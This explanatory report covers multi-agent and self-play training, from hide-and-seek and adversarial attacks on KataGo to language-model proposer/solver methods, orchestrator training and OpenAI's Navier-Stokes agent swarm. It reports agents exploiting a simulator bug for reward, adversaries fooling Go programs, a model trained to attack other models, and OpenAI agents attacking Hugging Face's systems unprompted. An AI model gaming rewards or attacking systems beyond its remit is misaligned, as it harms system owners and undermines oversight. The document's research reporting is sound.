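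Hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team received these rewards. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area, but they received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

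The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make shelters.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers learned to move ramps up to a shelter and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
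5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" on it to the shelter.
6. Hiders learned to lock every box before building.

The hiders also divided up the work, often each fetching a different box for a shelter. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box surfing was possible because a quirk in the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore move the box while riding it. The agents exploited other flaws too, such as when some hiders ran out of the play area using boxes as shields. A seeker gets the same reward whether it finds a hider through a clever search or a physics bug, so training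 strengthens whichever works.

The progression depended on the training setup. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less between games, and training failed when they used much smaller batches of experience for each update. They acknowledge that the environment probably allows no strategies beyond the six stages. The experiment supports the claim that rivals can create new tasks for each other, but it also shows that new tasks stop appearing once the environment allows no further strategies.

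Baker and colleagues tested what else the agents had learned by training them further on each of five new tasks in the same simulator, with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others that had first trained with a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
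| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
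| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents that started from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had played hundreds of millions of games in which building shelters helped them, yet they had no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder instead. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the details of hide-and-seek for further training to separate them easily. They think the agents did better on the other three tests by reusing general ways of representing the scene rather than skills.

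These tests set a fairly easy standard of generality, since only the task changed. Even so, hide-and-seek training gave a small and inconsistent advantage. The experiment is much better evidence that competition produces complicated behaviour than that it produces abilities an agent can use elsewhere.

### Training on many games in XLand

DeepMind aimed for generality more directly in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates a huge variety of games, many of them multiplayer. DeepMind trained agents on many of these games, then tested them on others it had held back, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Without further training, the agents earned at least some reward in every test game that a person could solve.

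This was a clear advance on agents that could play only one game. But every XLand game used the same simulated physics and built its goals from the same kinds of objects and relations, so unseen games were still fairly similar to the training games. Much of the variety also came from the program that generated the games, so the result doesn't show how much the other agents contributed. It could equally support training a single agent on a very wide range of tasks.

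### The Go programs that amateurs can fool

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that has played millions of games against an opponent of its own strength still has easy weaknesses. They studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to a position.

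The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and the researchers fixed this with a simple rule. They then trained another adversary, which exploited a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures them. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the stones. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a strength well above any human's, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Giving KataGo more time to search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

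The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which in turn beats amateurs. The three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, and this cycle is a counterexample that includes a player far above human level.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

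KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program at a superhuman setting. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others more thoroughly.

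By the end of 2023, KataGo had received over twice as much of this special training. A new adversary still beat it in 91% of games when KataGo used a modest amount of search, though enough to play at a superhuman level. This adversary used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that ran 65,536 simulations per move.

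For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race, in which they trained a version of KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new version. The final version could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, though only 4% at 4,096. The arms race made attacks harder but didn't remove the underlying weakness, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring.

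The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, the type used in language models. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games against an adversary that used the ring.

Because a very different network had the same flaw, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spots as the learner. If the network misjudges large rings, neither side will try to exploit one, and the games will contain few examples to learn from.

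A league with exploiters, like AlphaStar's, might discover such tricks during training, and both research teams suggest trying methods of this kind. AlphaStar's results don't show whether this would work, because its opponents on the public server didn't know whom they were playing and so couldn't study its weaknesses over repeated games.

Poker researchers worried about this kind of exploitation from the start. Brown told the AI company Imbue's podcast that his poker work had taught him that people are "really good at sniffing out weaknesses and finding exploits". His team therefore looked for an equilibrium, a strategy that opponents couldn't beat even if they knew it. In theory, idealised versions of self-play reach such a strategy in Go as well, but KataGo became stronger than any human without finding one.

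### A general method, but narrow players

AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, whereas earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on decades of specialised engineering. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well. AlphaStar likewise needed a separate network for each of StarCraft's three races.

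Even small changes to a game could require more training. Dota 2's publisher regularly altered the rules and the heroes, and OpenAI kept changing its own software. Berner and colleagues developed techniques they called "surgery" to transfer a trained network into a modified version with as little loss of skill as possible. They used surgery more than 20 times in ten months. One new version of the game came out so late that OpenAI switched to it only eight days before the match against OG. Surgery avoided restarting training from scratch, but the network still had to train under the new rules to use them well.

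The methods also relied on conditions that games provide and most other work doesn't. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator to search with, and all these programs could play enormous numbers of games that a computer could score automatically. A scientist choosing an experiment can't play out its consequences thousands of times before deciding, and there is no rule a computer can check to determine which of two programs has written the better history book.

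## How are language models trained with other agents?

Games gave AlphaZero and its successors an opponent and an automatic score. Most tasks people give language models have neither, so developers who want to train a model with other agents must decide what those agents do and where the reward comes from. Researchers have mainly tried four arrangements: another agent sets tasks for the model, plays against it, works with it on a joint answer, or takes orders from it.

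### Turning a score into an update

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward, and less likely to produce attempts like those that scored below it. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

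A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gets its baseline by comparing attempts at the same question with one another. The advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $n$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are correct, the numbers swap round: a success counts for only +0.58 and a failure for −1.73. If all eight attempts get the same mark, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question.

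As the model improves, it therefore needs harder questions, and another model could supply them.

### A proposer sets the tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in two roles. As proposer it writes a task, and as solver it attempts the task. The tasks are about short computer programs, because a computer can run a program and check the answer. Each one involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. In the first two types of task, the solver sees two of the three and has to supply the third:

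- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program give a certain output.
- **Induction:** write the program, given a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs. Other examples stay hidden to test the answer.

For deduction and abduction, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
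2. The computer runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, load potentially harmful software packages or give different results each time. Otherwise, the result completes the task.
3. The solver attempts the task several times. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, $s$.
4. Both roles receive a reward, and the update adjusts the one network that plays them.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward for a valid task depends on the solve rate:

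$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver never solves or always solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the solve rate, so a task with a solve rate of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.75. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver can only just manage, and the reward for a given task falls as the solver improves.

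The proposer and solver don't play a zero-sum game, and the training would work badly if they did. If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could write a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could recover it from the output. The task would be valid, but the solver would learn nothing from it. Brown gave a more general warning to Latent Space in 2025. Self-play in two-player zero-sum games finds a defensive strategy, which suits chess, but he expected the same kind of self-play to produce "really weird behavior" in mathematics.

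Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, give the two roles to separate copies of a model and train them in turn. They also do without a program that checks the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer stands in for the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the proposer's reward as

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

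where $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The reward is 0 when all attempts agree, 1 when half of them do and 0.5 when a quarter do. A share of zero is impossible, since the most common answer has at least one attempt behind it.

The weakness is that $p$ measures agreement, not accuracy, so a question looks too easy if the solver makes the same mistake every time. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* also objects that uncertainty shows only how confused the solver is. The paper aims to teach a model to use tools on images, and a question can be confusing without needing a tool. Even so, R-Zero's method produced gains outside mathematics. After three rounds, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3.81 points higher on general reasoning tests.

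Several groups have since applied the idea to other kinds of work. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses it to teach models to call software tools. It freezes the proposer while the solver trains on a fixed set of tasks, sorted by difficulty, which avoids non-stationarity within that stage. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information, using an external search system instead of human-written questions and answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third learner, a judge, to extend the method to tasks without checkable answers.

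### What the solver can do elsewhere

Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned little that they could use on other tasks. Training transferred better in Absolute Zero, in which Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model, only on coding tasks it set itself. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, and its average on three programming tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected programming problems improved in mathematics by only 0.65 points on average.

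The combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. But direct practice on good mathematics problems was still the better way to improve at mathematics. The model trained on 57,000 problems scored 41.6% in mathematics, and another trained on 484,000 examples scored 45.8%.

Some of the results are based on very few questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, the coder model went from 6.7% to 20%, which is four more correct answers. The gains also depended on the starting model. Versions of the coder model with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on human-selected problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that worried Zhao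 and colleagues, who called for more safety work on this kind of training.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the data added at this stage, and the method seems to work best on models that have already learned a lot from human text and code.

A sceptic could also call Absolute Zero single-agent training with an automatic supply of exercises, because the proposer and solver share a network and the proposer never replies to anything the solver does during a task. It is multi-agent in that each role's reward depends on the other's changing behaviour. The label matters less than whether a fixed program that picked tasks with a solve rate near 0.25 would do as well as a proposer that learns. If it would, the benefit comes from the difficulty of the tasks, and a second agent is only one way to find tasks of that difficulty.

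### Self-play in text games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by having it play against itself in three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. On each turn, the model reads the state of the game and which player it is, then writes out its reasoning and a move. The only reward comes at the end, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Both players' turns are used to update the same network.

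The two roles may not be equally easy. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and some of its wins are due to that instead of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each role in each game, and update it after every game:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1 - \alpha) R_p \qquad\qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the reward of player $p$ in game $G$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the baseline changes. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has been averaging a reward of +0.4 and the second −0.4. Ignoring the small change to the baseline from the latest game, a win has an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4 for the second. A draw has an advantage of −0.4 for the first player, because it is worse than that player's average, and +0.4 for the second.

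If both roles shared one baseline, their rewards would cancel out and the baseline would stay near zero. The model would then learn nothing from a draw, and an advantage that came from its role would count as skill. When Liu and colleagues trained without separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. After about 200 updates, it was leaving the space for its reasoning empty, and what it had learned no longer carried over to other tasks.

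With separate baselines, it carried over surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two tests of science and general knowledge, none of which had anything to do with the games. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 73.4 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 34.0 |
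| Imitating 25,000 expert games | 74.2 | 13.7 | 51.1 | 39.7 |
| Self-play in Kuhn poker only | 76.4 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 43.4 |
| Self-play in all three games | 78.2 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 44.5 |

The model that played only Kuhn poker averaged 42.0% on the six mathematics tests, up from 32.4%. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning and found habits useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. They think each game teaches something different, but adding the other two games raised the average by only 1.1 points.

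It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from having an opponent that learns. Base models have had little practice at laying out their reasoning and giving a final answer, so almost any training that makes them do this might raise their scores. Imitating expert games generated by a larger Qwen model accounts for 5.7 of the 10.5 points without any self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from self-play.

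However, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had already been trained in reasoning still improved. Training against fixed opponents, the closest comparison, did worse than self-play because the model learned to exploit those particular opponents. The experiment is decent evidence that an adapting opponent helps small models learn from these games, but it doesn't show that games would help a much larger model that has already practised on millions of mathematics problems.

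### Sharing the work on one answer

Language models can work as partners as well as rivals. One can draft an answer, and another can find the mistakes in it. The simplest way to build such a team is to give one trained model a different prompt for each role. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) optimized the prompts of a planner, an executor and a critic without changing the model's weights. Under a fixed budget, the planner and the critic ended up with empty prompts, and neither role ever changed what the executor did.

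Joint training changes the weights instead, so each model can adapt to its role and to the others. In MAPoRL, which Park, Han and colleagues described in 2025, several models answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds of discussion. A separate network, the verifier, scores the result mainly on whether the answers are correct, and adds a bonus for discussion that corrects mistakes or persuades the other models. Reinforcement learning trains the models together to increase this score. Park and colleagues found that training the models individually wasn't enough to make them collaborate well.

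In ReMA (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one agent reads the problem and writes a plan, and the other uses both to work out the answer. Both agents earn a reward when the answer is correct. Training alternates between them, updating one while the other stays fixed. Tool-R0 addresses non-stationarity in the same way.

The third example, MALT (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to pairing a writer with a critic. A generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner writes the final version. The three models start as copies of one model and then train on different data. MALT collects this data before updating the models, so they don't continuously adapt to one another the way rivals do in self-play.

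Training can also target individual skills that teamwork needs. Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes games between a speaker and a listener that teach models to express the right amount of confidence, explain their reasoning faithfully, and accept good persuasion while resisting bad. For instance, a speaker could earn a reward when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, which would discourage bluffing. The games often use small models as partners for the larger model being trained, which saves computing power.

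### Who earned the team's reward?

Suppose a writer and a critic share a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The writer drafts a correct answer, the critic objects to a step that was fine, and the writer ignores the objection. GRPO gives both agents the same positive advantage, so the critic becomes more likely to raise false objections. In another run, the critic finds a real error but the writer fails to fix it, so training makes the useful criticism less likely.

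These mistakes tend to average out over many runs, because good criticism leads to a correct answer more often than bad criticism does. But larger teams need more runs. In a simplified case where each of $N$ agents adds an independent amount with variance $\sigma^2$ to the team's reward, the total has variance $N\sigma^2$, and each agent's behaviour accounts for only $1/N$ of it. The developer then needs roughly $N$ times as many runs to measure the effect of one agent's choice as precisely as if that agent worked alone.

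An agent may also learn little because it has too little effect on the reward. If the writer is nearly always right by itself, the reward is nearly always the same whether the critic is sharp, careless or silent, so training does little to improve the critic.

GRPO adds another difficulty because it compares attempts at the same question, but critics in different runs review different drafts, so they aren't answering the same question. A mediocre critic that receives a nearly perfect draft will look better than an excellent critic that receives a hopeless one.

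MALT assigns credit to its agents by branching. The generator writes several drafts, the verifier writes several critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes several final versions for each critique. The value of a critique is the share of its final versions that are correct, and the value of a draft is the average value of its critiques. For example, a draft might get three critiques, the first leading to three correct final versions out of three, the second to one and the third to none. The critiques then have values of 1, 0.33 and 0, and the draft has a value of 0.44. Since the critiques all respond to the same draft, the differences in their values must come from the critiques themselves or from chance in the refiner. Training then makes high-value outputs more likely.

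Branching takes a lot of computation because the number of answers multiplies at every turn. Three drafts, with three critiques each and three final versions for each critique, give 27 answers to one question. A ten-turn discussion that branched three ways at each turn would give 59,049. Rerunning the discussion with one agent's message removed, to see how much the reward falls, takes less computation but still requires an additional run for every message. A centralised critic avoids the reruns but must first be trained to make good predictions.

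### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided much of the problem in Kimi K2.5, an open model it released in January 2026. Its technical report describes an orchestrator that can create up to 100 subagents. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their output as input, as it would the result of a web search.

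The orchestrator is therefore the only learner, and its environment stays stationary. If the team fails, training still has to determine which of the orchestrator's decisions caused the failure, but not how much each of a hundred learners contributed to it.

A reward for the final result alone was not enough, because an orchestrator can simply do everything itself, one step after another. At the start of training, delegation often goes badly, so the model may give it up before it gets any good at it. Moonshot added two temporary rewards:

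$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, so that it tries delegating at all. By itself, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ would encourage the orchestrator to launch many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights on these two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$ by the end.

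Moonshot encouraged useful parallel work by limiting the length of each run, measured in what it calls critical steps. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 5, 8 and 10, the stage has 2 + 10 = 12 critical steps, although the agents took 25 steps in total. Adding a subagent for a small side job leaves the count at 12, but splitting the 10-step job into two 5-step jobs lowers it to 2 + 8 = 10. The measure therefore favours breaking up the longest job rather than simply adding subagents.

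Frozen subagents can't learn to be better subordinates. If they write confusing reports or don't mention when an instruction makes no sense, the orchestrator has to learn to work around these problems. It may also learn habits that suit those particular subagents but work less well with their replacements.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

Moonshot published its reward and said which weights it trained. OpenAI has disclosed that it does some multi-agent training, but very little about how.

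OpenAI's interest in multi-agent training goes back at least to the release of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. It then began recruiting a multi-agent research team. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We view multi-agent as a path to even better AI reasoning." In 2025, Brown told Latent Space that OpenAI was interested in both cooperation and competition. He thought that much earlier work relied too heavily on hand-made rules. He also no longer thought a model needed a special component to predict other agents, because sufficiently capable models seemed to develop that ability by themselves.

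The clearest statements came in interviews in September 2026, which Understanding AI reported. Brown confirmed that OpenAI's models sometimes train with other agents and with tools for sending messages, but called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed to perform better alone. Brown attributed the later improvement mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful.

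A single model does better the longer it thinks, but waiting three years for an answer is impractical. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown says OpenAI wants groups of agents to do that thinking in parallel, though this loses some efficiency because no single agent has all the context. This is a reason to train agents to work together, and it has little to do with the arms races that Ngo and Leibo had in mind. OpenAI also uses competition to train GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models to find their flaws, but that training has a narrower purpose.

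Other conclusions about OpenAI are inferences. Understanding AI presumes that something besides the models' general ability changed, since Brown found the training so hard. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, forming teams and dividing up the work without being told to. Understanding AI also attributes this teamwork to training with other agents. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a similar model that had trained alone, and a strong model might have picked up much of the same behaviour from human writing about teams.

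Anthropic and Google seem to have made no comparable statement. Anthropic has described an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, also has an experimental feature, off by default, that lets a team of agents message one another and share a list of tasks, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026). These examples show agents running together, but not whether Anthropic trained its models with other agents, because a model that has learned to use tools can send a message as it would use any other tool. Google DeepMind's researchers have argued for multi-agent training for years, and the company used it to train AlphaStar, but that isn't evidence about how it trained its Gemini language models. The lack of a statement from either company is weak evidence in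 either direction, because laboratories publish few details of their training.

Brown's remarks don't include enough detail to identify even OpenAI's method. He doesn't specify whether the other agents are copies that learn at the same time or frozen models like Moonshot's subagents. He also doesn't specify whether each agent receives its own reward or the group shares one, which affects what an agent has reason to do when its own success conflicts with the group's.

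## Is multi-agent training becoming the main route to more capable AI?

Public evidence suggests that multi-agent training is probably not yet the main route to more capable AI. But most of that evidence comes from running many finished models together, which is different from training them together. A group of agents might solve more problems than one agent even if each had trained alone, and a model that had trained among other agents might be better at work it does by itself.

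A developer could measure what multi-agent training adds by training two copies of the same model, one alone and the other among other agents, using the same amount of computing power for each. Both copies would then be tested individually and in groups. No developer of a frontier model seems to have published such a comparison. Results from running agents in groups still matter, because developers have less reason to train models for teamwork if teams do no better than single agents.

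### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had proved that a singularity can form. Their proof covers the case where a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

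The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. The work went as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others tried to find a breakdown.
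2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a breakdown in a related and easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity.
3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. The researchers used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
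5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the pieces of text a language model writes) and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on what OpenAI charges for its best public model. If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes. They probably did most of their thinking alone, since they wrote around 48,000 tokens for every message.

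Two days after the announcement, Business Today (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the result. NPR reported that by 22 September the Lean code had compiled without errors and mathematicians largely agreed that the proof was correct, although several found the 166-page paper almost unreadable.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the paper and the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of an estimate in Lemma 8.6 that is stronger in the paper than in the Lean version. Because of this mismatch, the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The agents therefore probably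 solved the problem, but the written proof needs to be checked separately.

### How much credit the swarm deserves

Even if the proof is correct, it's hard to tell how much the swarm contributed, because OpenAI had nothing to compare it with. Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried, because running so many agents is very expensive. The Euler result, which surprised OpenAI's researchers, took only about 100 agents. The researchers also changed several other things during the run, including the model and the information they gave it.

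Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He works on multi-agent systems, so he has no obvious reason to understate their contribution.

But he was giving an opinion rather than a measurement, and it's hard to divide the credit between the model and the parallel work. If the proof needed both a very strong model and a great deal of parallel work to be ready by 5 September, removing either would have meant no proof by that date. He also didn't separate what the model learned alone from what it learned with other agents. OpenAI sometimes trains its models among other agents, so some of the ability of the "very powerful model" he praised could have come from multi-agent training.

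### Do teams beat single agents on equal terms?

More controlled tests give mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, as described by Understanding AI, includes a test of groups of up to 100 agents. Going from one agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement, and larger groups added much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly increased speed.

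Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using agents to search for security flaws. In the first, 45 agents coordinated through a shared forum, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or roughly one per 100,000 tokens. In the second, independent agents searched assigned sections of the code without communicating, and they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or roughly one per 310,000.

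However, the independent agents were told to search the core code, and about half of the swarm's flaws were outside it. In the core code, the swarm found about one flaw per 200,000 tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure, which is reasonable given that one side of the comparison rests on 21 flaws. The swarm may therefore have found more flaws in total more because it could search anywhere than because it had a forum. A fairer test would have let the independent agents search anywhere too.

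The choice of model seems to have mattered more. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found the 266 flaws, while a coordinated group running the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41. But the two runs may not have used the same number of tokens.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks coordination would help more in a real attack. One agent can find a flaw in a single piece of code without help, but an attacker often has to chain together flaws in several places, and agents can use each other's discoveries to work out what to look for. Many agents can also do more before the defenders react.

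Dylan and colleagues made the strictest comparison of computing use. They gave a team of a planner, an executor and a critic the same total number of model calls for improving its prompts as a single agent. On 134 text-based household tasks from ALFWorld, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. When the researchers gave the team two to three times the computing power without counting the extra against it, it only matched the single agent, at 73.9% each. On WebShop, a shopping test scored from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could be due to chance.

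Researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reached the opposite conclusion in a paper released on 17 September 2026. They compared several kinds of team with individual agents, and Understanding AI reports that the teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. A team also completed one task at which the solo agent failed entirely.

### Why the results differ

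These two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because they tested different tasks and teams. The Microsoft and Berkeley researchers found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way. ALFWorld indicates only success or failure at the end of each task, and its tasks are short enough for one agent to keep track of everything relevant.

On a long task, a single agent can reach the limit on how much text it can consider at once, and more time doesn't remove that limit. In a team, each agent can concentrate on its own part, and checks along the way let the others build on work known to be sound. This could explain how a team finished a task that a well-funded single agent never did.

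The kind of team matters too. Dylan and colleagues used a small model and kept its 7 billion weights fixed. They think such a model can't develop separate roles, since the planner and critic have no knowledge that the executor lacks. They also assigned the roles in advance, whereas the agents in Anthropic's security search chose their own specialisms. With only 134 tasks, the test could have missed a real benefit of several percentage points. The result is good evidence against adding a planner and a critic to a small model out of habit, but weak evidence about swarms of frontier models.

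Studies also differ in what they hold equal. Comparing a team with a solo agent at equal numbers of calls or tokens shows which uses computing power more efficiently, while comparing them at equal time is more useful to someone with a deadline. Because its members can work in parallel, a team can be much less efficient than a solo agent and still finish sooner. Giving the solo agent plenty of resources, as the Microsoft and Berkeley researchers did, tests whether a team can do something that one agent can't.

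Teams of agents lose some performance because information is scattered among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option, and each agent also had facts of its own that the group needed to find the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

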